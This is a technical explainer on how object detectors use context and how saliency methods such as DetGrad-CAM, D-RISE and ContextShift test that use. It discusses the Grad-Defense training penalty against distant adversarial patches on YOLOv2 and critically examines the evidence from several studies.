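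In HAG-XAI's own results on image classifiers, fitting the maps to gaze made them more human-like but mostly less faithful. The 2024 journal version of *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* also measured trust, and found that users trusted the fitted maps more, even for classifiers. For detectors, it reports gains in plausibility, faithfulness and trust.

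Liu and colleagues accept that a faithful explanation may also include features unlike those people use, and leave these to future work. One precaution would be to fit the eight numbers on a detector known to use the right evidence, then keep them fixed when examining one that may not. The COCO test kept the numbers fitted on the driving images, but the detector it examined had no known fault.

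## Training YOLOv2 to use less context

A detector that processes the whole image in one pass can use an object's surroundings to recognise it. *Context in object detection* (Jamali, Davidsson and colleagues, 2025), a review of more than 265 publications, gives the example of a keyboard in a poor photograph, which is hard to recognise alone but easy in front of a monitor. Context can also cause failures. *Adversarial Patches Exploiting Contextual Reasoning in Object Detection* (Saha, Subramanya and colleagues, 2019) showed that content placed far from an object can stop YOLOv2 from detecting it. This was an early version of the paper that introduced DetGrad-CAM.

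This is why they made maps of single detections and also trained a version of YOLOv2, called Grad-Defense, to depend less on context.

### A penalty on gradients outside the box

Grad-Defense adds a term to YOLOv2's usual training loss. For each detected box, training computes the gradient of the box's confidence Y with respect to the feature maps of layer 16. At every position, it adds up the absolute gradients over all channels, then divides by the total over all positions:

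$$\beta_{ij} = \frac{\sum_k \left| \dfrac{\partial Y}{\partial A_{k,ij}} \right|}{\sum_{a,b} \sum_k \left| \dfrac{\partial Y}{\partial A_{k,ab}} \right|}$$

These values add up to 1, so each is the share of the score's sensitivity that lies at one position. The extra loss is minus the share inside the box:

$$\ell = -\sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{box}} \beta_{ij}$$

It reaches its minimum of −1 when the whole gradient lies inside the box. The box comes from the detector, so this part of the training can also use unannotated images.

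In the row of five cells, the first boat's score has a gradient of 2 for the boat in cell 2 and 1 for the water in cell 1. If the box covers only cell 2, the share of the gradient inside the box is 2/3 and the loss is about −0.67. Reducing the water's weight to 0.2 raises the share to 2/2.2, or 0.91. Doubling the boat's weight to 4 also raises the share, to 0.8, but leaves the effect of the water unchanged. The penalty therefore limits the influence of context relative to the object's influence, but does not necessarily reduce it in absolute terms.

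The early version of the paper gives the formula without absolute values. Gradients of 3 and −3 in two channels outside the box would then cancel, so the penalty would not count them. A negative total outside the box could also push the share inside above 1, which would reward the detector for using an object's surroundings as evidence against it.

The penalty also differs from a DetGrad-CAM map, which multiplies each gradient by the activation at the same position. A feature that is absent from the image therefore adds nothing to the map, but its gradient still counts in the penalty. This is appropriate because the penalty is meant to limit the effect of whatever might appear near an object as well as what is already there.

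Saha and colleagues chose layer 16 because it gave the best results. The design of YOLOv2 suggests that this is because everything that reaches the score passes through that layer. On a 416-pixel image, layer 16 has a 26 × 26 grid, which the next step shrinks to 13 × 13. To help detect small objects, Redmon and Farhadi also send a copy of the finer grid past several deeper layers and join it to those layers' output near the end of the network. A penalty on one of the bypassed layers would miss this copy.

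### Accuracy with and without the penalty

The tests used PASCAL VOC, with a separate set of images for each of the 20 classes. The altered images had different content in the top left corner, covering less than 6% of the picture. Saha and colleagues used only images in which no object of the class overlapped this corner, and they ignored false detections there. Any loss of accuracy therefore had to come from detections elsewhere in the image. The table gives the mAP of each model.

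| Model | Unaltered images | Altered images | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary YOLOv2 | 76.85 | 56.24 | 20.61 |
| Gradient penalty at layer 16 | 76.09 | 64.84 | 11.25 |
| Training on objects pasted into foreign scenes | 65.67 | 60.35 | 5.32 |
| Narrow filters after layer 16 | 59.55 | 59.57 | −0.02 |
| Penalty on pixel gradients | 65.80 | 48.97 | 16.83 |
| Training on altered images | 70.47 | 50.47 | 20.00 |

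The gradient penalty removes almost half of the loss and lowers the score on unaltered images by only 0.76 points. A drop this small may be normal variation between training runs, especially as some classes had few test images (36 for sheep). Potted plants lost 5.1 points and bottles 3.3, while buses gained 2.5. Small objects may need their surroundings more, as Jamali and colleagues suggest, although cars, which are often small in these pictures, gained 1.1.

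The loss of 20.61 points on the altered images shows how strongly distant content can influence a detection, not how much the ordinary detector normally relies on distant context. A plain white square or random noise in the same corner did not lower its accuracy, so the detector hardly needed what was there before.

Training on pasted objects targets the reliance on context more directly. Saha and colleagues cut an annotated object out of one photograph, pasted it at the same location in another and blurred its border. A boat might end up in a living room, where the surroundings no longer help to identify it. *Modeling Visual Context is Key to Augmenting Object Detection Datasets* describes a 2018 method with the opposite aim. A network predicts from the surroundings of an empty box whether an object belongs there, and the method pastes objects only into boxes where the network's confidence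 is high.

The detector trained on foreign scenes lost only 5.32 points on altered images, less than half as much as the one with the gradient penalty. It was still less accurate on them, because its accuracy on unaltered images was 10.42 points lower. Context is probably not the only reason for this gap, since pasting also blurs the objects' borders, puts them in the wrong lighting and covers parts of the second photograph.

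The results differ widely between classes, which the averages don't show. Training on pasted objects, which breaks the link between an object and its background, lowered the score for chairs on unaltered images by 20.4 points but left aeroplanes slightly better off, at 79.9 compared with 79.3 for the ordinary model. On altered images, this training helped aeroplanes much more than the gradient penalty did. They scored 70.8 with the training, 50.9 with the penalty and 29.7 with neither.

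In the network with narrow filters, every filter after layer 16 is 1 × 1 and so cannot combine neighbouring positions. Its accuracy is the same on both kinds of image, but mostly because the altered corner lies outside the receptive fields of most of its outputs. The layer sizes given by Redmon and Farhadi imply that these fields are 182 pixels wide, compared with 566 pixels for ordinary YOLOv2. The altered corner can therefore affect only 36 of the network's 169 output cells, compared with 144 in ordinary YOLOv2.

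With this immunity, the network scores 17.3 points lower on unaltered images. Again, not all of the drop comes from losing context, because objects wider than 182 pixels do not fit into the receptive field. Scores fell from 77.0 to 43.0 for sofas and from 87.6 to 54.5 for trains, but only from 79.5 to 74.0 for cars. Saha and colleagues had expected a fixed limit to hurt the detection of large objects, so they preferred a penalty that adapts to the size of the box. They also point out that narrower filters reduce the network's capacity.

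The three ways of reducing context therefore give different estimates of how much context contributes to mAP on ordinary images: 0.76, 11.18 or 17.30 points. The last two are probably too high because each of those methods also damages something else. The first may be too low because a detector can satisfy the penalty and still use some context.

### Tidier maps as evidence

Saha and colleagues also compare DetGrad-CAM maps from the two detectors. They observe that the maps from Grad-Defense contain less context, and conclude that this detector uses less of it. This reasoning is partly circular, because the maps are computed from the same gradients that the penalty shrinks.

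In the five-cell example, reducing the water's weight from 1 to 0.2 changes the element-wise map for the first boat from (2, 8, 0, 0, 0) to (0.4, 8, 0, 0, 0), so the water's share falls from 20% to about 5%. Anyone who knew the training had succeeded could have predicted this without the map. At most, tidier maps confirm that the penalty's effect carries over to new images.

Saha and colleagues do not say which layer their maps come from, and how circular the comparison is depends on that layer. If the maps also come from layer 16, they measure nearly the same thing as the training loss, differing only in how they treat the activations and the signs of the gradients. Maps from a deeper layer would be less directly tied to the loss, but each position in them depends on a larger part of the image, so a map confined to the box would be even weaker evidence that the detector ignores the surroundings.

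The same problem arises outside object detection. *Learning from the Right Regions* (Faruqui and Dubey, 2026) trains chest X-ray classifiers to keep their Grad-CAM maps inside boxes drawn by radiologists. For each abnormality, the penalty is the share of the map's strongest values that falls outside that abnormality's boxes. In EfficientNet-B1, the share of the whole map inside the boxes rose from 0.140 to 0.625, while mAP rose only from 0.635 to 0.669. In ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, the share rose from 0.060 to 0.403 and mAP hardly changed.

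The classifiers may have switched to evidence that was just as useful, or the maps may have changed more than the reasoning behind the predictions. The maps alone cannot show which happened. Faruqui and Dubey warn that better agreement with the boxes is not direct evidence of causal faithfulness, because they use Grad-CAM both as the training signal and as their main measure of success. ODAM-Train, which also trains on a detector's own maps, made those maps more separate but lowered their faithfulness scores.

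The accuracy figures for Grad-Defense are better evidence because the penalty does not involve the altered images. Training could have moved the gradients into the box without making the detector more resistant, for instance by raising the boat's weight and leaving the water's effect unchanged. The gain of 8.60 points on altered images shows that distant content did have less influence. When the content was tailored to each image, the gain fell to 5.89 points (61.31 mAP for Grad-Defense and 55.42 for the ordinary model). Even this content may not have been the most damaging possible for Grad-Defense, so its resistance could be weaker than these figures suggest.

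### Context that is already inside the box

Even a heatmap that lies entirely within the box does not show that the detector did not use the surroundings, because each position in a deep feature map already contains information from a wide area of the image.

The five-cell detector shows how this can hide context. Suppose the network first stores its weighted sum of boat and water in a new channel C, then reads the score from the box's own cell:

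$$C(p) = 2\,A_{\text{boat}}(p) + A_{\text{water}}(p-1), \qquad Y_p = C(p)$$

For the first boat, C is 8 + 2 = 10. Nothing about the detector has changed, but its element-wise map now depends on the layer:

$$\text{earlier layer: } (2,\ 8,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0) \qquad \text{layer with } C\text{: } (0,\ 10,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0)$$

In the second map, all ten points are on the boat, including the two that came from the water. A gradient penalty at this layer would already be at its minimum of −1, so it would not train the detector to stop using the water.

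*Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in networks that classify an image by comparing its parts with learned examples. These networks compute their similarity maps in the second-to-last layer, where a highlighted region often depends on parts of the image outside it. Sacha and colleagues call this spatial explanation misalignment and propose ways to measure and compensate for it.

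In YOLOv2, a position at layer 16 has a receptive field 166 pixels wide, or 40% of the width of a 416-pixel image. Positions just inside the edge of a box can therefore contain information from up to 75 pixels beyond it. For a box of 100 × 100 pixels, the positions inside can contain information from an area of 250 × 250 pixels, more than six times the box's area, and the penalty allows the detector to use all of it.

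Grad-Defense is therefore better described as limiting distant context than as removing context. Jamali and colleagues distinguish local context, such as the keyboard and cup near a monitor, from global context, which covers a wider area or the whole scene. A detector could incur no penalty and still use the keyboard to find the monitor. This might be one reason the penalty reduces accuracy so little.

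It might also explain part of the 11.25 points that Grad-Defense still loses on altered images, since some objects are so close to the changed corner that its content enters their boxes at layer 16. Training may also not have moved the whole gradient into the box. Even if it did, a zero gradient outside the box rules out only the effect of small changes, and the alteration is large. Saha and colleagues do not report the loss by distance from the corner, which would help to separate these explanations.

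### Moving to an earlier layer

Earlier layers have smaller receptive fields, so their maps show more precisely where the evidence is. The table gives the receptive field sizes for four levels of YOLOv2 on a 416-pixel image, calculated from the layer sizes that Redmon and Farhadi list. The last column shows how far the receptive fields of positions inside a box can extend beyond its edge.

| Level | Grid | Receptive field, pixels | Reach beyond the box, pixels |
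|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 416 × 416 | 1 | 0 |
| Last layer before the fourth max-pooling step | 52 × 52 | 62 | 27 |
| Layer 16 | 26 × 26 | 166 | 75 |
| Last layer before the detection head | 13 × 13 | 374 | 171 |

Moving from layer 16 to the 52 × 52 grid cuts the reach from 75 pixels to 27. A map from that grid could separate a boat from water 50 pixels away, whereas a map from layer 16 might place that water on the boat.

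But the features at earlier layers are less meaningful, and Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM maps became progressively worse at locating objects when computed from earlier layers. There are also more non-linear steps between an earlier layer and the score, so the products of gradients and activations can be further from the true contributions. A map from an earlier layer shows more precisely where the evidence is, but may be less reliable about how much that evidence matters.

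The penalty on pixel gradients is the extreme case, because pixels contain no information from their neighbours and the receptive-field problem disappears. Yet this training reached an mAP of only 65.80 on unaltered images and 48.97 on altered ones, worse than ordinary YOLOv2 on both. A pixel's gradient is a weak indication of whether the detector is using a boat or a patch of water, which may make it a poor target for training. Saha and colleagues do not report how the penalty performs at the layers between the image and layer 16, so one of those layers could offer the best compromise.

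Comparing maps from several layers of a trained detector takes little work. If a map from layer 16 stays inside the box but one from the 52 × 52 grid also marks the water beside it, the detector may be using context that the first map does not show, as in the example with channel C. The extra marks could also be noise. Covering the water and rerunning the detector would help to show whether it uses the water.

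## D-RISE and ContextShift: changing the image to test for context

Covering the water and rerunning the detector tests one guess about which context matters. D-RISE works without an initial guess by covering thousands of random combinations of regions and using the detector's outputs to work out which regions mattered. Because it doesn't use gradients, it also works on detectors whose internal values are unavailable.

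### How D-RISE builds a map

To make each mask, Petsiuk and colleagues start with a coarse grid, usually 16 × 16 cells, and keep or black out each cell with equal probability. They enlarge the grid until it is slightly larger than the image, which softens the edges of the cells, and crop it at a random offset so that the cell borders fall in different places each time. For most of their examples, they made 5,000 masks per image.

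The detector then runs on every masked image. Its boxes may shift, change class or vanish, so D-RISE compares each new box d with the original detection t:

$$s(t, d) = \text{IoU}(t, d) \cdot \cos(P_t, P_d) \cdot O_d$$

P is a box's list of class probabilities, and O is its objectness, if the detector supplies one. A box with an IoU of 0.8, a cosine similarity of 0.9 and an objectness of 0.7 scores about 0.50. Because the factors multiply, a box in the wrong place scores low even if its class is right. The best score among all the new boxes becomes the weight w_i of mask M_i, and the map is the weighted sum of the masks:

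$$L = \sum_i w_i M_i$$

Take the first boat's box in the row of five cells, which depends only on the water in cell 1 and the boat in cell 2. Suppose that hiding a cell sets its activations to zero, and use the class score as the weight. Averaged over all 32 possible masks, the map is

$$(3,\ 4.5,\ 2.5,\ 2.5,\ 2.5)$$

The three irrelevant cells still have some brightness because each is visible in half of the masks and so receives half of the average score. Subtracting this baseline of 2.5 from every cell leaves (0.5, 2, 0, 0, 0), which gives the boat 80% of the brightness and the water 20%, as in the element-wise map.

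The floor helps to explain why so little of a D-RISE map's energy falls on the object. Xiang and colleagues measured 9% to 12% of the energy inside the box for five detection transformers on COCO. In the example, subtracting the floor raises the boat's cell from 30% of the total to 80%. Scaling a real map for display subtracts only its lowest value, and random noise leaves most of the background above that.

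D-RISE can also find evidence that a gradient misses because the score has levelled off. In the earlier example with two activations of 2 and a blank element-wise map, hiding either activation lowers the score from 3 to 2, so D-RISE detects both.

The target box doesn't have to come from the detector, so D-RISE can make a saliency map for an object that the detector missed. For one missed backpack, the map highlighted the straps. Petsiuk and colleagues took this as a sign that the detector had recognised the straps as relevant and failed at a later step.

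### Taps and planted markers

D-RISE scores highest in the pointing game for both boxes (0.966, against 0.730 for plain gradients and 0.523 for Grad-CAM) and outlines (0.846, against 0.520 and 0.421). A poster by Petsiuk and colleagues swaps the two sets of scores. This must be a mistake, because an outline lies inside its box and so cannot be easier to hit.

The other tests were closer. D-RISE scored 0.044 on deletion against 0.046 for plain gradients, but was clearly better on insertion, with 0.562 against 0.456. These tests also favour D-RISE, because they scored boxes with the same similarity formula that D-RISE uses to build its maps, while the gradient maps explained only the class probability. ODAM, a stronger gradient method, later beat D-RISE in some tests and lost to it in others.

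The tap helped to detect sinks in more than one image. Petsiuk and colleagues cropped, aligned and averaged the maps of all detections of a class, and the average map for sinks was bright above the box. The researchers realised only after seeing this that COCO's annotators had left the tap out of the box. Whether the tap counts as context therefore depends on where annotators draw the box around a sink.

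There is no known correct map to compare these maps with, so Petsiuk and colleagues also built detectors with a deliberate bias. They put a coloured dot at the top left corner of the box around every fire hydrant in COCO, and another at the top right corner for every stop sign, then trained YOLOv3 on the altered images for 50 epochs. On images without the dots, the mAP for these two classes fell by about 11% and 13% in relative terms, which suggests that the detector had come to depend on the dots.

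Moving a dot could then produce errors. In one image, the detector reported a hydrant in the background, and the D-RISE map highlighted the dot. In another, a yellow dot caused a false stop sign detection, but the map for the real stop sign in that image did not depend on the dot. The average map for hydrants also had a bright spot in the top left corner, so someone could have noticed the bias without knowing about the dots.

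This is better evidence of faithfulness than the pointing game because the researchers knew what the detector had learned to use. But they show only a few selected errors and don't report how often D-RISE found the dot. It is also unclear why the detector called one hydrant a bottle, because the researchers blame the hydrant's bottle-like top in the text but the dot in the figure caption. The dots sat at the corners of the boxes during training, so the test provides little evidence about context far from an object.

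### Run time, noise and mask size

With 5,000 masks, D-RISE took about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN. One run covers all the boxes in an image, so the time per object is lower in crowded scenes. Using 2,000 masks, Xiang and colleagues measured 7 to 16 seconds per object on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, and 18 seconds or more on COCO.

Using fewer masks saves time but adds noise. In the five-cell example, the water in cell 1 stands out from the irrelevant cells by 0.5. With 100 random masks, the typical error in that difference is about 0.46, so noise could easily hide the water's effect. With 5,000 masks, the error is about 0.06. Halving that error would take four times as many masks.

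Real images have far more cells, and the noise can persist. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) ran RISE, the version for classifiers, several times on each of 1,000 ImageNet images. Only 389 images produced maps that agreed closely enough across runs to count as converged. Even 32,768 masks may be too few for some mask settings, according to the study.

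Cell size also matters. On an image 640 pixels wide, a 16 × 16 grid has cells 40 pixels wide, so one cell may hide a tap together with part of the sink. A 30 × 30 grid has cells about 21 pixels wide and can separate the two, but it has 900 cells instead of 256, and Petsiuk and colleagues found that its maps had more speckles. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) reports that smaller occlusions tend to give more precise maps when an image contains several objects of the same class.

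According to *Towards Better Explanations for Object Detection* (2023), D-RISE works well only if someone tunes its settings for each object. The paper proposes a rival, D-CLOSE, which uses the same settings for all object sizes and runs 1.4 times faster. Although the paper is promoting its own method, the criticism is fair, because a user who tries several mask sizes in D-RISE gets several maps and can't tell from them which one to believe.

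### Evidence that detectors mostly use the object

Lau, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Adversarial Objects*, argued that detectors pay too little attention to context, a conclusion that seems to contradict the tap example. They collected 7,934 unaltered photographs on which a detector had made confident mistakes, such as calling a shark an aeroplane. The underwater setting should have counted against that label.

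Lau and colleagues draw part of their evidence from integrated gradients, a method that averages a pixel's gradients while the image changes gradually from blank to complete, then multiplies that average by the total change in the pixel. They applied it to the highest-scoring box in each of 1,000 random images, using the detector EfficientDet-D4. For most classes, more than half of the attribution lay inside the box.

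The two findings are compatible. In the five-cell example, integrated gradients would attribute 80% of the score to the boat and 20% to the water. Removing the water would lower the score from 10 to 8, so a detector that reported only boxes scoring above 9 would no longer report the boat. A detection can therefore depend on context even when most of the attribution falls inside the box. The share inside the box can also understate the role of context if positive and negative attributions outside it cancel, and Lau and colleagues do not say whether they added the values with their signs.

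There are also exceptions to "most classes". In *Analysing object detectors from the perspective of co-occurring object categories*, Nemes and Jordan (2018) painted over every object of one COCO category in grey, reran the detectors and repeated this for all 80 categories. When people were painted over, the average precision for snowboards fell to 34.8% of its normal value in Faster R-CNN and to 60.0% in YOLOv2. Painting over any other category changed the average precision for zebras by no more than 0.2%.

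Painting over the people reduced the detection of snowboards more than painting over the snowboards themselves did. This is less surprising because a snowboard painted grey keeps its outline. Painting over the people also leaves large grey shapes beside the snowboards, which may explain part of the drop in detection.

Lau and colleagues also replaced backgrounds. They cut out the object detected with the highest confidence in each image, placed it in six new scenes, including a forest, a road and an underwater view, and matched the new box to the old one. The class probability of the matched boxes changed little on average, but the researchers don't explain how they counted a box that had disappeared. They used Mask R-CNN, a two-stage detector, so the test can't confirm the attributions for EfficientDet-D4.

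### Changing the scene but keeping the object

*ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) counts the boxes a detector loses when an object's context changes. The benchmark starts from 4,952 COCO photographs and changes the context in two ways. The first keeps a single object in its own scene but moves, rotates, shrinks or enlarges it and fills the hole it leaves. The second leaves the objects as they are and replaces the background with a plain colour, a smooth gradient, blurry noise or a photograph of another place.

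Only some of these changes isolate context. Shrinking an object removes detail, and turning it on its side changes the pattern that the detector has to recognise. Moving it is a cleaner test, and it had a much smaller effect. The five detectors missed 16.4% more of the moved objects on average, compared with 93.5% more of the rotated ones. (The paper's summary prints the first figure with a minus sign, but its results for the separate detectors average to an increase.)

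For the new places, the researchers measured how well each object class o fits each type of scene p:

$$\text{NPMI}(o, p) = \frac{\log \dfrac{P(o, p)}{P(o)\,P(p)}}{-\log P(o, p)}$$

P(o, p) is the share of images that show the scene and contain the object. The measure ranges from −1 to 1 and is zero when the object and scene occur together as often as they would by chance. Pizza scores 0.87 with a pizzeria, about zero with a pub and −0.18 with a Zen garden.

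The main test used 1,079 photographs with one object each. Zlotnikov and colleagues pasted each object into 30 scenes, ranging from the least to the most compatible with it, and blended its edges and brightness with the new surroundings. They chose scenes in which another detector had found no objects. The table shows how the results changed from those on the original photographs, counting only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.25. The last column gives average precision across the new scenes as a share of its value on the original photographs.

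| Detector | Missed objects | False detections | All detections | Remaining average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | +90.2% | −60.8% | −44.2% | 0.81 |
| D-FINE | +151.5% | −33.2% | −31.2% | 0.87 |
| Faster R-CNN | +227.1% | −41.8% | −34.9% | 0.89 |
| RF-DETR | +183.9% | −53.2% | −42.9% | 0.78 |
| YOLO26M | +158.6% | −47.8% | −36.3% | 0.93 |

All the detectors, which include a two-stage model (Faster R-CNN), a one-stage model (YOLO26M) and three transformers, missed many more objects. The percentages may exaggerate the change because they are relative to a number that can be small. If Faster R-CNN had missed 5 objects in 100 before, an increase of 227% would mean it now missed about 16. The drop in false detections is partly due to the design, since the new scenes contain little that a detector could mistake for an object.

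Replacing the background with a solid colour raised the number of missed objects by 13.3% on average, while replacing it with a new scene raised the number by about 46% in a second test that used all 4,952 photographs. The wrong scene may therefore harm detection more than a plain background does. But solid colours also make an object's outline easier to see, and these images kept the other objects, which are context too.

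### Losing the box or losing confidence

A detector can miss an object in a new scene because it no longer puts a box there, or because it gives the box too low a score. Zlotnikov and colleagues distinguish these cases with a very low score threshold. They count an object as having a candidate if any box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with it and a score of at least 0.01. Then they compare the scores of objects that have a candidate both before and after the change. The table divides the new scenes into five groups by compatibility.

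| Compatibility of the scene | Change in objects with a candidate | Change in candidate score |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | −22.5% | −3.3% |
| Second fifth | −7.3% | +0.3% |
| Middle fifth | −3.6% | +0.8% |
| Fourth fifth | −5.9% | +0.7% |
| Highest fifth | −9.9% | −0.6% |

Candidates disappear much more often than the surviving ones lose confidence. This explains most of the apparent conflict with Lau and colleagues, who tracked the probability of matched boxes and found little change. The second column shows nearly the same quantity, which also changes little.

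The split is less clean than the table suggests. Suppose ten objects all have a score of 0.9, and a new scene reduces two of the scores to 0.005 and leaves the rest alone. Those two candidates count as "disappeared" and the average score of the others is unchanged, even though the detector lost nearly all confidence in the two. A box that shifts until its IoU is 0.45 also counts as lost. However, the researchers found that scores went straight to zero with few intermediate values, which makes a gradual loss of confidence unlikely. Their candidates are also the detector's final outputs, so for Faster R-CNN the test doesn't show whether the first stage failed to propose the region or the second stage rejected it.

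Pasting can itself make an object harder to detect, but the loss of 22.5% of candidates in the least compatible scenes must come largely from the scenes. The images in the middle row went through the same cutting and blending and lost only 3.6%. The overall pattern also remained when Zlotnikov and colleagues varied the blending from a raw paste to heavy smoothing.

The weaker results in the most compatible scenes are harder to explain. The researchers suggest that detectors learn narrow expectations about lighting, size and position in familiar scenes, which a pasted object does not meet. This is plausible but untested. Performance also peaked at intermediate compatibility in unaltered COCO photographs, but there both the objects and the scenes differ between groups.

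Some of the dependence on context seems avoidable. Adding about 11,000 images with swapped backgrounds to the training set of YOLO26M reduced missed objects by 17.7% on ordinary photographs. The detector that Saha and colleagues trained on foreign scenes lost more than ten points of mAP on such photographs. The swapped-background images made up only about 9% of YOLO26M's training set, which may explain the difference, although the two studies also used different detectors and pasting methods.

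### Checking one detection in two steps

Averages over thousands of images don't show whether context mattered for a particular box. A gradient map can help identify which part of the surroundings to examine, and altering the image can test whether that part mattered. Suppose a detector labels a box as a sink with a class score of 0.80, and there is a tap above the box and a mirror higher up.

The first step is to make an element-wise map for the sink's class score, preferably at two or more layers. Say the map from the earlier layer marks the tap and leaves the mirror dark. The tap is then the first thing to test. This step takes a fraction of a second, but it can miss context in several ways:

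- If the score has levelled off, the gradient at the tap may be close to zero even though the tap matters.
- At a late layer, the tap's influence may appear inside the sink's box because of the receptive field.
- The tap may affect the position of the box and not its class, which would require a separate map for the top edge.

If time allows, D-RISE can provide a second list of suggestions that doesn't depend on gradients. It is also the better starting point when the detector has missed a sink.

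The second step is to remove the tap, fill the gap with the surrounding wall and rerun the detector. The results worth recording are whether any box still overlaps the sink at a very low threshold and, if one does, its class score and its IoU with the original box. Recording only the score would miss a box that vanished or moved.

Suppose the box stays in place but its score falls from 0.80 to 0.45. The edit itself might have caused the drop, so the test also needs the same edit on a patch of bare wall of the same size and distance from the sink. If that lowers the score only to 0.78, the tap was responsible for most of the change. Repeating the test with a different fill, such as a blur, helps rule out the possibility that the score fell because the first fill looked like something else.

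An unchanged score is weaker evidence, because the detector might recognise the sink from either the tap or a soap dispenser beside it, so removing one has no effect while the other remains. Removing them separately and then together would reveal this. The mirror is also worth testing even though the map left it dark, because otherwise an error in the map carries over into the removal test. Removal can only test context that is already in the picture, not content that might appear there later, such as the corner patterns that Saha and colleagues used to mislead YOLOv2.
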